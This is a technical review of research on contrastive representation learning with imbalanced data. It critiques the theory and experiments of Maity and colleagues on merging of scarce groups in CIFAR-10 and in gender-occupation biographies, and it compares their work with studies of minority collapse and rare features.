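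The paper gives distance ratios of 0.48 for the cut to 16 nodes and 0.35 for the cut to 4. The 0.35 agrees with the cosines, since (1 − 0.83)/(1 − 0.52) is 0.35. The 0.48 is probably a mistake, because the cosines give 0.30/0.48, or about 0.63. It equals 1 − 0.52, which is the distance between the groups before any cut. The fourfold cut to 16 nodes therefore brought the groups closer by about 37%, not by half.

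In the simulation, the effect appears in graphs with only a few dozen nodes per group, although the theorem concerns graphs that grow without limit. The simulation generates its links from the same model as the theorem and leaves its vectors equally free to move, so it is not independent evidence that real encoders work this way.

### Whether a weak connection prevents merging

For larger graphs, Maity and colleagues minimised the group objective itself, varying group 1's share while keeping the shares of groups 2 and 3 equal. They report that with a connectivity of 0.4 between groups 1 and 2, the two groups' vectors become identical once group 1's share falls below 1/64. They also report that with a connectivity of 0.1, the groups don't merge even when group 1 is severely underrepresented, and the cosine between their vectors is below zero at shares under 1/64.

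The paper's result for weak connections conflicts with its own training objective. Suppose groups 2 and 3 lie opposite each other, as they nearly do when group 1 is very scarce. Let c be the cosine between groups 1 and 2, so the cosine between groups 1 and 3 is −c. At c = 0, group 1 is equally far from both large groups. The large groups have equal shares, so their repulsions on group 1 cancel, and only the attraction between groups 1 and 2 remains. Moving group 1 toward group 2 therefore lowers the objective, however weak the connection. The objective is convex in c, so its minimum must lie at a positive c.

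In the worked example with a connectivity of 0.1, groups 2 and 3 are almost exactly opposite at a share of 1/64, with a cosine of about −0.999. Accounting for the small deviation gives the 0.56 in the table, which is well above zero.

The discrepancy could have at least two causes. The inequality in the claim about weak connections could be reversed, since the same passage describes extreme scarcity as π₁ > 2⁻⁶, where it must mean π₁ < 2⁻⁶. The objective gives a negative cosine for a weakly connected group with a large share. Alternatively, the numerical search may have stopped too early, since the force on group 1 is proportional to its share and becomes very small when the share is small.

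The disagreement matters because the paper concludes from this result that scarce groups without a close neighbour don't merge. In the worked example, a weakly connected group does stay further from its neighbour than a strongly connected one, but it still moves closer as it becomes scarcer. Its cosine similarity to the neighbour rises by 0.74 as its share falls from 1/3 to 1/64, compared with 0.33 for the strongly connected group.

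Maity and colleagues support their conclusion with the example of dogs, which suffered least in a later classification test when they were the scarce class in CIFAR-10. They describe dogs as arguably disconnected from the other classes. This is doubtful, because CIFAR-10 also contains cats, which look more like dogs than most of the other classes do.

### How temperature limits the merging

The claim that strongly connected groups become identical also needs a qualification, because it depends on the temperature. As group 1's share approaches zero, with groups 2 and 3 on opposite sides, the best cosine c satisfies

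tanh(c/τ) + sinh(c/τ)/cosh(1/τ) = 1 + α/β

Here, sinh(x) is (exp(x) − exp(−x))/2, cosh(x) is (exp(x) + exp(−x))/2, and tanh(x) is sinh(x)/cosh(x). The left side of the equation is the repulsion on group 1 from its own loss and the losses of the large groups, and the right side is the attraction.

If the attraction exceeds the repulsion even at c = 1, the groups merge completely. With connectivities of 0.4 and 0.9, this happens only at temperatures above about 1.1. At a temperature of 1, the cosine never exceeds 0.94, no matter how scarce the group becomes.

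Developers usually set the temperature well below 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the cosine between the same two groups is 0.63 with equal shares and approaches 0.73 as group 1's share goes to zero. That limit corresponds to a distance ratio of about 0.72, compared with 0.13 at a temperature of 1. The model can therefore produce partial merging about as large as that between automobiles and trucks, whose ratio was 0.78. The match could be a coincidence, since the connectivities are invented.

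### Gaps in the proof

The proof of Theorem 3.2 relies on Lemma C.2, which is false as stated. The lemma concerns the differences between an example's actual links to other examples and the links expected from the connectivities. It states that if each difference is multiplied by the other example's vector, the average of the products shrinks to zero as the graph grows, for every possible choice of vectors.

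A simple choice of vectors shows that this is wrong. Suppose an example has a connectivity of 0.4 with a group. Each link then differs from its expected value by 0.6, and each missing link by −0.4. If the linked examples in the group have any unit vector u and the others have −u, the negative differences multiply negative vectors, so all the errors point in the same direction. Their average length is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, however large the graph becomes. The proof shows only that the error vanishes for vectors fixed in advance, which is weaker than the lemma.

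The theorem doesn't need the full lemma, however, because the loss averages over all examples, and one set of vectors can't line up with the random errors of every example at once. The differences for all pairs form an n × n matrix. By random matrix theory, the operator norm of this matrix, which is the most it can stretch any vector, grows only about as fast as √n. This limits the total error in the attracting term to a multiple of 1/√n, whatever the vectors are, so the loss does converge to the simplified version in the proof. The argument controls only the average over all examples, so a few of them may still sit away from their group.

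The proof also has a gap for groups with few links among their own members. It replaces each group with its mean vector and then searches only over means of length one. But a spread-out group has a mean shorter than one, and the proof doesn't rule out that spreading these groups out could give a lower loss.

In some graphs, splitting a scarce group into two distant halves can give a lower loss than keeping it at one point. This can happen when the group's members have no links to one another but are equally connected to two large groups on opposite sides of the sphere. Nothing attracts the members to each other, and the group can't approach one large group without moving away from the other. The theorem needs an extra condition to exclude such cases. The three-group examples above don't have this problem, because their best arrangements put each group at a single point.

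### What the model leaves out

The model's graph is dense, meaning each example is linked to a fixed fraction of all the others. In the worked example with equal shares, a member of group 1 is linked to 43% of the dataset. SimCLR's graph is much sparser, because photographs of different automobiles are linked only if some of their altered copies look the same.

Saunshi and colleagues measured how often this happens in CIFAR-10. For each class, they trained a network to identify which of its 5,000 photographs an altered copy came from. The network was right more than 99.5% of the time on new copies, including those made with SimCLR's usual alterations. Since almost every copy can be traced to its source, there are hardly any links between photographs even within a class, and probably fewer still between automobiles and trucks.

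The theory is weaker for sparse graphs. The random errors in the attracting term shrink roughly as one over the square root of the average number of links per example. If that number stays small as the dataset grows, the errors don't disappear and the proof no longer works. In the extreme case where no altered copies of different photographs overlap, each photograph has links only to its own copies, so the loss can't favour placing automobiles near trucks.

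If overlap is so rare, automobiles and trucks must get similar representations mostly because the network gives similar images similar vectors. The model leaves out this effect by letting the vectors move freely. Saunshi and colleagues showed how much the network matters by adding a few pseudorandom pixels to each CIFAR-10 photograph and its copies, so that every copy identified its source and copies of different photographs could not overlap. A Vision Transformer and an MLP-Mixer used these pixels to reach a very low loss, but classifiers built on their representations did little better than guessing. A ResNet did not use the pixels and had a much higher loss, but its representations still worked well for classification.

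The encoders in the merging experiment were also ResNets. A different kind of network might represent different groups as similar, or merge them to a different degree. The theory can't predict this, because its connectivities describe the data and not the network.

One way to keep the model is to define connectivity as a summary of everything that makes an encoder treat two examples as similar, including the network's design. The argument about attraction and repulsion would then still be a reasonable guide to what happens when one group is scarce. But nobody could measure this connectivity from the data before training, so the model would explain merging after the fact without predicting which groups will merge. Maity and colleagues infer that automobiles and trucks are connected in CIFAR-10 from the merging and the appearance of the photographs, without estimating connectivities.

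The model also gives every member of a group the same connectivity, so an automobile that looks like a truck is no more likely to be linked to a truck than any other automobile is. Because all members of a group end up at the same point, the model can't show whether real merging affects the whole group or mainly the members that most resemble the neighbouring group.

The explanation depends on repulsion from a third group, but scarce classes also merge in SimSiam, which has no negatives. Either SimSiam's predictor and stop-gradient have an effect similar to repulsion, or some of the merging comes from the network's tendency to produce similar outputs for similar images. The second possibility would also apply to SimCLR, and the experiments don't separate the loss's contribution from the network's.

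## Two related effects: scarce groups merging with each other, and rare features learned weakly

Maity and colleagues made only one CIFAR-10 class scarce at a time. When several classes are scarce at once, they can merge at a point far from any large class. Researchers first described this effect, called minority collapse, in ordinary classifiers trained with labels.

### Minority collapse in classifiers

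In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) predicted minority collapse from a simplified model and then found it in real networks. The model keeps only the last layer of a classifier, which stores one vector per class. An image's score for a class is the dot product of the class vector and the image's representation. Representations can take any value, within a limit on their average squared length.

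Fang and colleagues split the classes into large and small ones and increased the ratio between their sizes. As the ratio rose, the vectors of the small classes turned toward each other, and beyond a certain ratio they coincided. At that point the classifier gives every small class the same probability for any given image, so it can only guess among them. They explain that the large classes dominate the loss, so minimising it spreads the large classes apart and squeezes the small ones together.

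They then trained two standard image networks, VGG and ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. The small classes' vectors became parallel once the ratio was high enough, and for VGG on CIFAR-10 this happened very close to the predicted ratio. Their proof covers only the limit as the ratio goes to infinity.

Two later papers made the conditions for minority collapse more precise. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (Hong and Ling, 2023) derives the exact threshold and argues that imbalance matters less as the dataset grows. *Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) shows that the effect depends on regularisation, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. With a small penalty, its model has no minority collapse at any finite imbalance ratio. A classifier therefore merges its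 small classes only if something limits how large its scores can get.

### The contrastive version

Contrastive learning has such a limit because its vectors have length one. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, by Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues, proves that minority collapse can occur in this setting at a finite degree of imbalance. The proof assumes that both members of a positive pair belong to the same class, that negatives are drawn at random from the whole dataset, and that vectors can move freely.

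For InfoNCE with a temperature of 1 and a very large number of negatives, the best arrangement minimises

Σₖ πₖ log(1 + Σⱼ πⱼ exp(hₖ·hⱼ − 1))

where πₖ is the share of class k and hₖ is its vector. Moving any two classes apart lowers this sum, so nothing in it attracts one class to another.

Because the objective is convex in the cosines between classes, Nguyen and colleagues can find the best cosines with a standard solver and work out the vectors from them. This works if the number of coordinates in each vector is at least the number of classes minus one. Language models may have far more classes than coordinates, and the best arrangement for that case is still unknown.

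The theorem on minority collapse covers one large class and several small classes of equal size. If the large class makes up at least 92.9% of the data, all the small classes end up at the single point opposite it. This threshold holds for any number of small classes and any number of negatives.

The result makes sense because almost all the negatives for a small class come from the large class. Training therefore pushes each small class as far from the large class as possible, and only one point on a sphere is farthest from it. The small classes also repel each other, but too weakly to matter when they are rare.

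### Tests on three classes

Nguyen and colleagues tested the theory on 3,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of birds, automobiles and airplanes. They trained a ResNet-50 to represent each photograph as a two-dimensional vector, so every representation lay in a disc and the well-trained ones ended up on its edge.

With shares of 50%, 25% and 25%, each class gathered near a single point. The cosine between the large class and each small class was −0.63, an angle of about 129 degrees, and the cosine between the two small classes was −0.21, or about 102 degrees. The solver's predictions matched these cosines to two decimal places. With equal shares, all three angles would be 120 degrees, so even this mild imbalance brought the small classes closer together.

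When the three classes had shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, the two small classes ended up at practically the same point, opposite the large one. The cosine similarity between the two small classes was at least 0.9999.

The 90% share is below the proven threshold. Minority collapse is guaranteed above that threshold but can also occur at lower shares. Solving the formula for three classes gives an actual threshold of almost exactly 90%.

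The threshold also depends heavily on temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the same calculation gives about 98.6%. At 0.1, the two small classes would together have to make up less than two billionths of the data. Lowering the temperature has much the same effect as weakening the penalty in a classifier, because small differences in angle then produce large differences in score. Complete minority collapse is therefore unlikely at the low temperatures developers normally use, although small classes could still move closer together.

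### Why the two theories predict different partners

In minority collapse, a scarce class moves away from the large classes, but in the block model of Maity and colleagues it moves toward a similar large class. The results differ because the block model allows an automobile and a truck to form a positive pair. Nguyen and colleagues rule out such pairs, so the two classes only repel each other.

To see both outcomes, suppose 90% of the data are trucks, 5% are automobiles and 5% are frogs. As in the earlier worked example, the connectivity within each group is 0.9, frogs have no links to the other groups, and the temperature is 1. The table gives the cosines that minimise the block model's objective as the connectivity between automobiles and trucks rises.

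| Connectivity between automobiles and trucks | Automobiles and trucks | Automobiles and frogs | Trucks and frogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.95 | 0.81 | −0.95 |
| 0.1 | −0.43 | 0.20 | −0.97 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | −0.46 | −1.00 |

With no links between automobiles and trucks, automobiles nearly merge with frogs, although the two have only scarcity in common. Nguyen and colleagues use a slightly different loss, which puts automobiles and frogs at practically the same point. With a connectivity of 0.4, automobiles lie on the same side of the sphere as trucks.

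A scarce group merges with a similar large group only if the links between them are common enough to outweigh the large group's repulsion. At a connectivity of only 0.1, two thirds of the attraction on an automobile is toward trucks, but trucks also supply three quarters of the repulsion in the automobile's own loss, so automobiles end up closer to frogs than to trucks.

### Which assumption fits training without labels

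Nguyen and colleagues present their theorem as covering unlabelled training, but its result requires more than positive pairs that share a class. SimCLR's pairs seem to meet the shared-class assumption, since both copies of a photograph show the same object.

If each positive pair in the case with shares of 90%, 5% and 5% consists of two copies of one photograph, merging the small classes opposite the large one gives a loss of 0.60. Spreading the photographs evenly around the circle regardless of class, with copies of the same photograph at the same point, gives a lower loss of 0.38, so the merged arrangement is not the best one.

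The proof misses this because, like the proof of Maity and colleagues, it compares only arrangements in which each class's mean vector has length one.

The tests don't reveal the problem because they used labels. For each photograph, Nguyen and colleagues averaged the loss over all photographs of the same class in the batch, even in the version they call unsupervised. With partners chosen this way, the even spread would have a loss above 0.8, because partners would often lie far apart.

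The theorem therefore describes contrastive learning with labels. Without labels, only resemblance connects the images in a class, and images from different classes can also resemble each other. So although the block model's links between groups are crude, they fit unlabelled training better than the assumption that no such links exist.

The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this, since scarce automobiles moved toward trucks and not toward deer. The experiments didn't test whether two scarce classes would also move toward each other, because the other nine classes were always complete. In a dataset with many scarce groups, some could merge with large groups and others with each other, depending on how much each resembles the large groups.

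### Features that contrastive training leaves out

Both theories treat a group as a single point and leave out what the encoder has learned about its members. Other researchers study which features an encoder learns. A feature is a pattern that some inputs contain, such as a wheel or a colour.

In contrastive training, an encoder can fail to learn a useful feature if an easier one already identifies the partner, an effect known as feature suppression. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) traces this finding to two papers from 2021. One of them, *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, showed that a few bits of easily learned information can completely prevent an encoder from learning a competing feature. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) demonstrates the effect by adding a different watermark to each CIFAR-10 photograph. Both copies of a photograph carry its watermark, so SimCLR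 can match them without using the object. Its loss quickly falls to zero, which leaves little training signal for learning what a dog or a horse looks like.

*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) shows which features a linear encoder loses first when it has fewer coordinates than it needs to represent every feature. Many encoders reach the lowest loss in this setting, including some that learn the feature that defines the class. But of these, the encoder with the smallest weights, which ordinary training may favour, keeps only the features with the highest variance.

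In their experiments with larger networks, adding random bits to CIFAR-10 photographs suppressed the features of the objects, and widening the network restored many of them. Accuracy on the finer of two sets of classes rose from 34% to 77% as the width grew from 4 to 128. They also proved that more coordinates don't always help, because the class feature can disappear from an encoder of any size if the alterations disturb it while leaving irrelevant features unchanged.

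Xue and colleagues assume balanced data, so their results don't directly concern scarce groups. But in their model, the variance of an occasional feature is its squared strength multiplied by the share of examples that contain it. One can infer that a feature found only in a scarce group would rank low in variance and be among the first lost.

### How rare features develop during training

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study rare features directly in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*. In their model, each input is a sum of a few features plus random noise, and some features occur more often than others. Both members of a positive pair contain the same features. The encoder is a simplified Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with one attention layer followed by one layer of neurons. The more closely a neuron's weight vector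 lines up with a feature, the more strongly the neuron responds to that feature.

They divide training into three stages:

1. Neurons begin to line up with features, while their response to noise fades. Each training step multiplies a neuron's alignment with a feature by a factor that is higher for common features. The advantage compounds, so rare features fall behind early.
2. Some neurons happen to start out well aligned with exactly one feature, and these "lucky neurons" come to specialise in it. Others learn mixtures of features.
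3. The weights settle. Each neuron responds strongly to one or more features and weakly to all the others.

At the end of training, the bounds on a feature's strength are proportional to its frequency relative to the most common feature, so one that occurs a tenth as often has bounds a tenth as high. Imbalance also weakens the guarantee on how many neurons specialise in a single feature, and it allows the other neurons to mix more features.

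The bounds are loose. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, the upper bound on the strength of a feature half as common as the most common one is about 300 times the lower bound. Ignoring constant factors, the theorem guarantees that roughly one neuron in 100 specialises in each feature if 100 features are equally common, but only one in 100 million if the rarest feature is half as common as the most common. That guarantee is the same for common and rare features, so the theorem doesn't prove that rare features get fewer neurons of their own.

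The simulations give clearer evidence. Liao and colleagues generated artificial data, varied how often the rare feature occurred, and repeated each setting 100 times. As the feature became more common, more neurons aligned with it, and the best-aligned neuron matched it more closely. A linear model trained on the representations also made smaller errors on new data.

In another run, with five common features and four rare ones, they list examples of specialised and mixed neurons. All seven specialised neurons in the list respond to common features. The rare features in the list appear only in mixed neurons, such as one that responds to two common features and one rare one. The list isn't complete, but it fits the idea that rare features often have to share neurons.

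### How weak features could cause merging

If an encoder learns rare features weakly, it could represent a scarce group much like a similar larger group. Automobiles and trucks share wheels, windows and roads. Even if automobiles are scarce, trucks provide plenty of examples of these features, so the encoder learns them well. The features that distinguish automobiles, such as a low roof, become as rare as automobiles. If the encoder learns them weakly, an automobile's representation consists mostly of what it shares with trucks.

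This explanation is an inference from the theory. Liao and colleagues study individual features, which occur independently of each other in their model, and don't measure distances between groups.

An example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each vehicle's representation has one shared feature and one distinguishing feature, both of strength 1. The cosine distance between an automobile and a truck is then 0.50. If the automobile's distinguishing feature falls to half its strength, the distance drops to 0.37, or 0.74 times its original value. If the feature disappears, the distance is 0.29, or 0.59 times the original. The groups don't merge completely even then, because trucks keep their own distinguishing feature.

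Like the block model, this account predicts that automobiles move toward trucks rather than frogs. It doesn't require an automobile to be paired with a truck, so it could apply even when altered copies of different photographs never overlap.

It could also explain why scarce automobiles in the CIFAR-10 experiment spread out by about 4%, whereas the block model places all members of a group at one point. Weakening a feature that all automobiles share would make them less alike. The evidence is slight, because an encoder that has seen only 50 automobiles might place new ones less consistently for other reasons. A better test would check whether features such as the roofline can still be read from the representations when automobiles are scarce.

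## Women surgeons: placed with men surgeons or with women dentists?

Unlike an automobile in CIFAR-10, which belongs to a single class, a person belongs to several groups at once. If women surgeons are scarce in the training data, an encoder could therefore merge them with either of two larger groups. Placing them with men surgeons would make the differences between men's and women's biographies fade. Placing them with women in a related occupation, such as dentists, would make professional differences fade and gender dominate.

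Maity and colleagues ask whether women surgeons are placed with men surgeons or with women dentists, and look for an answer in a large set of online biographies. They find a few groups that lie closer to the same gender in another occupation than to the other gender in their own, but it is much less clear that underrepresentation is the cause.

### The biographies and the encoder

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built a dataset of the same name from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that begin with a name and a phrase such as "is a nurse", and kept the 28 most frequent occupations. This gave them 397,340 biographies, with occupations ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The median biography has 72 tokens, which are roughly words. The task is to predict a person's occupation from their biography without its first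 sentence, which states the occupation. They inferred each person's gender from pronouns, and acknowledge that dividing people into men and women erases those who don't fit either category.

*Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) lists the number of men and women in each occupation. The column headings are evidently swapped, since the table shows ten times as many male nurses as female ones. With the headings corrected, the table lists 11,637 male and 2,023 female surgeons, and 9,573 male and 5,240 female dentists.

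Maity and colleagues took BERT, a pretrained language model, and trained it further on the biographies with SimCSE, making one pass through the training data in batches of 64. They tried several settings and kept those that best predicted occupation, which favoured encoders that keep occupations apart. They measured distances on the quarter of the biographies they had held out of training.

### What decides between the two directions

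In the block model, the attraction a group exerts on women surgeons is proportional to its size multiplied by its connectivity with them. Suppose women surgeons have a connectivity of 0.9 with each other and 0.4 with both men surgeons and women dentists. If we ignore everyone else, men surgeons supply about 54% of the attraction, women dentists 24% and other women surgeons 21%. Men surgeons attract more strongly than women dentists only because there are more of them. For women dentists to match them, a link with a woman dentist would have to be 2.2 times as likely as a link with a man surgeon.

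However, women dentists, physicians and nurses together number 42,801, nearly four times as many as men surgeons. Even if each link to them is less likely, their combined attraction could keep women surgeons on the women's side of the sphere.

An encoder can also keep both kinds of information. Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, study images that have a class, such as clock or butterfly, and a style, such as photograph or sketch. In their block model, the probability of a link between two images depends on whether they share both attributes, only the class, only the style, or neither. They prove that contrastive training keeps class and style information if a link is more likely between images that share one attribute than between images that share neither, and most likely between images that share both. In their experiments, a classifier identified an image's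 style from a contrastive encoder's representations with 8% error, and two styles were about as easy to separate as two classes.

Occupation and gender can take the place of class and style. Let s be the connectivity between people who share both, o between people who share only an occupation, and g between people who share only a gender. Shen and colleagues use a variant of the contrastive loss that is easier to analyse than InfoNCE. If the four groups are equally large and the encoder has enough coordinates, this loss is lowest when the dot product between any two groups is proportional to their connectivity. The cosine distance from women surgeons to women dentists, divided by their distance to men surgeons, is then

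(s − g) / (s − o)

With s = 0.9, o = 0.40 and g = 0.43, the ratio is 0.94. This small difference in resemblance is enough to put women surgeons closer to women dentists than to men surgeons, even though no group is scarce.

### The gender distance ratio

Maity and colleagues measure the same kind of ratio in their trained encoder. For occupations A and B, with D as the average cosine distance, it is

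GRH(A, B) = D(less common gender in A, same gender in B) ÷ D(less common gender in A, other gender in A)

For surgeons and dentists, gender representation harm (GRH) is the distance from women surgeons to women dentists divided by the distance from women surgeons to men surgeons. A ratio below 1 means that women surgeons are closer to women dentists than to men surgeons. The name "gender distance ratio" describes this measure without assuming that anyone is harmed.

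The conference slides give the ratios for ten of the 28 occupations. Seven of the ten rows are:

| Group | Attorney | Composer | Dentist | DJ | Model | Paralegal | Physician | Professor | Rapper | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women attorneys | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Women surgeons | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
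| Men physicians | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| Men models | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Women composers | 1.12 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Women DJs | 1.18 | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Women rappers | 1.22 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.23 | 0.95 | 1.19 |

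Maity and colleagues highlight that women attorneys are closer to women paralegals than to men attorneys (a ratio of 0.94), and that women surgeons are closer to women dentists than to men surgeons (0.95). Men physicians are closer to men surgeons (0.96), and men models to men DJs (0.95). From the full results for all 28 occupations, they also point out that women architects are closer to women interior designers (0.95), women chiropractors to women personal trainers (0.96), and men nurses to men dentists (0.97). Most of these pairs are clearly related occupations.

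These gaps are small. The average distance between men and women in the same occupation varies a lot between encoders. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) measured the average cosine between men's and women's biographies within each occupation of the same dataset. The mean over occupations was 0.38 for one widely available encoder and 0.78 for another. A ratio of 0.95 would correspond to a difference in cosine of about 0.03 in the first and 0.01 in the second. Maity and colleagues publish only the ratios, so the size of the difference in their encoder is unknown.

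They also trained only one encoder on the biographies and give no margins of error. Their test data contain about 500 women surgeons and 2,900 men surgeons, which makes nearly 1.5 million pairs from only 3,400 people. Yadav reports that an early version of the audit treated every pair as an independent observation, which made a difference of 0.0046 between two encoders look almost certain. Resampling people instead of pairs avoids this mistake. This could matter a great deal for the ratios of women rappers, because the test data probably contain only about 34 of them.

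### Scarce women who stay with their male peers

Women DJs and women rappers are among the scarcest groups in the dataset, with 211 women DJs (14% of DJs) and 136 women rappers (10% of rappers). They are mostly much closer to the men in their own occupation than to women in other occupations, which is the opposite of what we would expect if scarcity made gender dominate. Women rappers are 23% further from women professors than from men rappers, and 12% further from women models. The only near exceptions are between these two groups. Women DJs are about as close to women rappers (0.99) as to men DJs, and women rappers are about as close to women DJs (1.01) as to men rappers.

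Across all ten rows in the slides, only 14 of the 90 ratios between different occupations are below 1. So in this encoder, sharing an occupation usually matters more than sharing a gender.

The ratios don't fall as groups become scarcer, either. The lowest ratio in the slides is for women attorneys, who make up 38% of their occupation. Maity and colleagues treat men as the less common gender among physicians, but the corrected counts are almost even, with 20,805 men and 20,298 women. A shortage of men among physicians therefore can't explain the 0.96 for men physicians and surgeons. Similarly, Maity and colleagues note that the ratios for women journalists are below 1 for many occupations, but women make up 49% of journalists.

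Occupations also differ in how closely they resemble others in the dataset, so this doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity. Rappers' biographies may stay together because few others resemble them.

### The supposed destinations are often small

The CIFAR-10 experiment measured merging as a scarce group's movement toward a larger one. Several of the low ratios don't fit that definition, because the group that supposedly moved is larger than the one it moved toward. The last column of this table shows how many times as likely a link to the related occupation would have to be, compared with a link to the other gender in the same occupation, for the two attractions to be equal.

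| Group | Other gender, same occupation | Same gender, related occupation | Gender distance ratio | Connectivity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women attorneys (12,531) | 20,182 men attorneys | 1,503 women paralegals | 0.94 | 13.4 times |
| Women architects (2,409) | 7,747 men architects | 1,185 women interior designers | 0.95 | 6.5 times |
| Men models (1,295) | 6,244 women models | 1,279 men DJs | 0.95 | 4.9 times |
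| Women chiropractors (705) | 1,973 men chiropractors | 656 women personal trainers | 0.96 | 3.0 times |
| Women surgeons (2,023) | 11,637 men surgeons | 5,240 women dentists | 0.95 | 2.2 times |
| Men nurses (1,738) | 17,263 women nurses | 9,573 men dentists | 0.97 | 1.8 times |
| Men physicians (20,805) | 20,298 women physicians | 11,637 men surgeons | 0.96 | 1.7 times |

Women paralegals make up 0.4% of the dataset and women attorneys 3%, so if either group moved because it was scarce, it was more likely the paralegals. The ratio can't show which group moved, because the distance between them is the same in both directions.

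The ratio for surgeons and dentists depends on which occupation is the starting point. Women are the less common gender in both, so the slides give two ratios, 0.95 starting from women surgeons and 1.00 starting from women dentists. Both use the same distance between the two groups of women, and they differ only because men and women surgeons are about 5% further apart than men and women dentists. The low ratio for women surgeons could therefore come as much from their distance to men surgeons as from any closeness to women dentists.

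Men paralegals provide a further check on the attraction weights. There are 268 of them, compared with 1,503 women paralegals and 20,182 men attorneys. If links of both kinds were equally likely, men attorneys would attract men paralegals 13.4 times as strongly as women paralegals would. The same calculation gives 13.4 for women attorneys, but the stronger attraction is then toward their own occupation rather than the related one. Men paralegals should therefore have the lower ratio, but theirs is 0.98, higher than the 0.94 for women attorneys.

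### Whether contrastive training caused the low ratios

The gender distance ratio, unlike the one for CIFAR-10, compares two distances inside a single encoder, so it shows where groups are but not whether they moved. Maity and colleagues say the natural imbalance of the biographies makes a balanced dataset infeasible, and they have no balanced encoder to compare with.

The low ratios may also come from BERT, which was pretrained on a large amount of text before the contrastive training on these biographies. If BERT already placed women attorneys near women paralegals, the contrastive training might have left them there, since it lasted only about 4,000 batches. Maity and colleagues report the ratios only after contrastive training.

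SimCSE also makes the attraction weights harder to apply. Gao and colleagues pair each text only with itself, so training never directly pulls two people's biographies together. Connectivity between two biographies can then only mean that the network responds to them similarly.

Group size does affect which biographies push each other apart. Of the 63 negatives for a woman attorney's biography in a batch, on average about 3.2 belong to men attorneys and 0.2 to women paralegals. Training therefore pushes her biography away from those of men attorneys far more often than from those of women paralegals. This could lower the ratio for women attorneys and paralegals even if nothing draws the two groups together.

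The slides partly fit this explanation. In the seven rows where women are the less common gender, the average ratio with other occupations falls steadily as the number of men in the occupation rises. It is 1.17 for rappers (1,274 men), 1.05 for dentists (9,573) and 1.00 for professors (65,049). But the rows for men don't follow the pattern. The average ratio for men paralegals is only 1.01, even though there are few women paralegals to push them away. Large occupations may also be more varied. For example, De-Arteaga and colleagues merged professors of every subject into one occupation, which would increase the distance between men and women professors whatever the training method.

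### Tightly packed dentists

Women dentists seem to be close to every group. Women attorneys and women professors both have a ratio of 0.98 with women dentists, although neither occupation is especially related to dentistry. Women rappers and women composers are both closer to women dentists (1.16 and 1.06, respectively) than to each other (1.18 and 1.10).

Tight packing would explain this, since a compact group can have a lower average cosine distance to many others than a spread-out group in the same direction. Some dentists' biographies are probably very uniform. *bias in bios*, an online viewer for the dataset, includes a dentist's entry consisting of a patient rating and a list of accepted insurance plans. But some physicians' entries follow a similar template, so this is weak evidence that dentists are unusual.

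Comparing columns within a row cancels out the distance to the other gender, which helps to separate the general closeness of dentists from a particular closeness to surgeons. Women surgeons are 5% closer to women dentists than to women physicians, but the figure is also about 5% for women DJs and composers and 4% for women rappers, so this gap is not specific to surgeons. Women surgeons are 8% closer to women dentists than to women professors, compared with 4% to 6% for women attorneys, composers, DJs and rappers. Women surgeons and dentists therefore do seem to have some particular closeness, but it explains only part of the 0.95.

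Women attorneys and paralegals pass this check more easily. Women attorneys are 8% closer to women paralegals than to women professors. In the other rows for women, the group is at most 4% closer to the paralegals than to the professors, and women composers are closer to the professors. The closeness between women attorneys and women paralegals is therefore specific to that pair.

Even so, packing must play some part here too. The table also compares each group with itself, and these ratios range from 0.92 to 0.96 across the ten rows. Women attorneys have a ratio of 0.95 with each other and 0.94 with women paralegals, so on average they are slightly closer to the paralegals than to one another. This can happen only if the paralegals are more tightly packed than the attorneys. By the same reasoning, women dentists are more tightly packed than women surgeons, and men DJs are more tightly packed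 than men models.

The same-group ratios also indicate what ratio complete merging would produce. For women attorneys and women paralegals, it would be 0.95 if the two groups were equally spread out. The reported ratio of 0.94 therefore looks like complete merging, but an invented example shows why the comparison is unsafe. Suppose the mean vectors have lengths of 0.50 for women surgeons, 0.47 for men surgeons and 0.60 for women dentists, and the women surgeons' mean is 20 degrees from the men surgeons' mean and 30 degrees from the women dentists' mean. The formula for average cosine distance then gives a ratio of 0.95 with dentists and a same-group ratio of 0.96, exactly as in the slides, even though the women surgeons' mean is closer in direction to the men surgeons' mean.

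Yadav found that such averages depend heavily on the overall layout of the representations. One kind of further training appeared to increase the distance between men and women in the same occupation. But when Yadav subtracted the average of all representations, or removed the directions in which they varied most, the difference between encoders became unstable and sometimes reversed. A ratio of two distances within one encoder is less affected, because a component shared equally by all the vectors shrinks both distances by the same factor. The ratio can still change if some groups have more of that component than others. Maity and colleagues don't report their ratios after either correction.

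### Names and pronouns as cues

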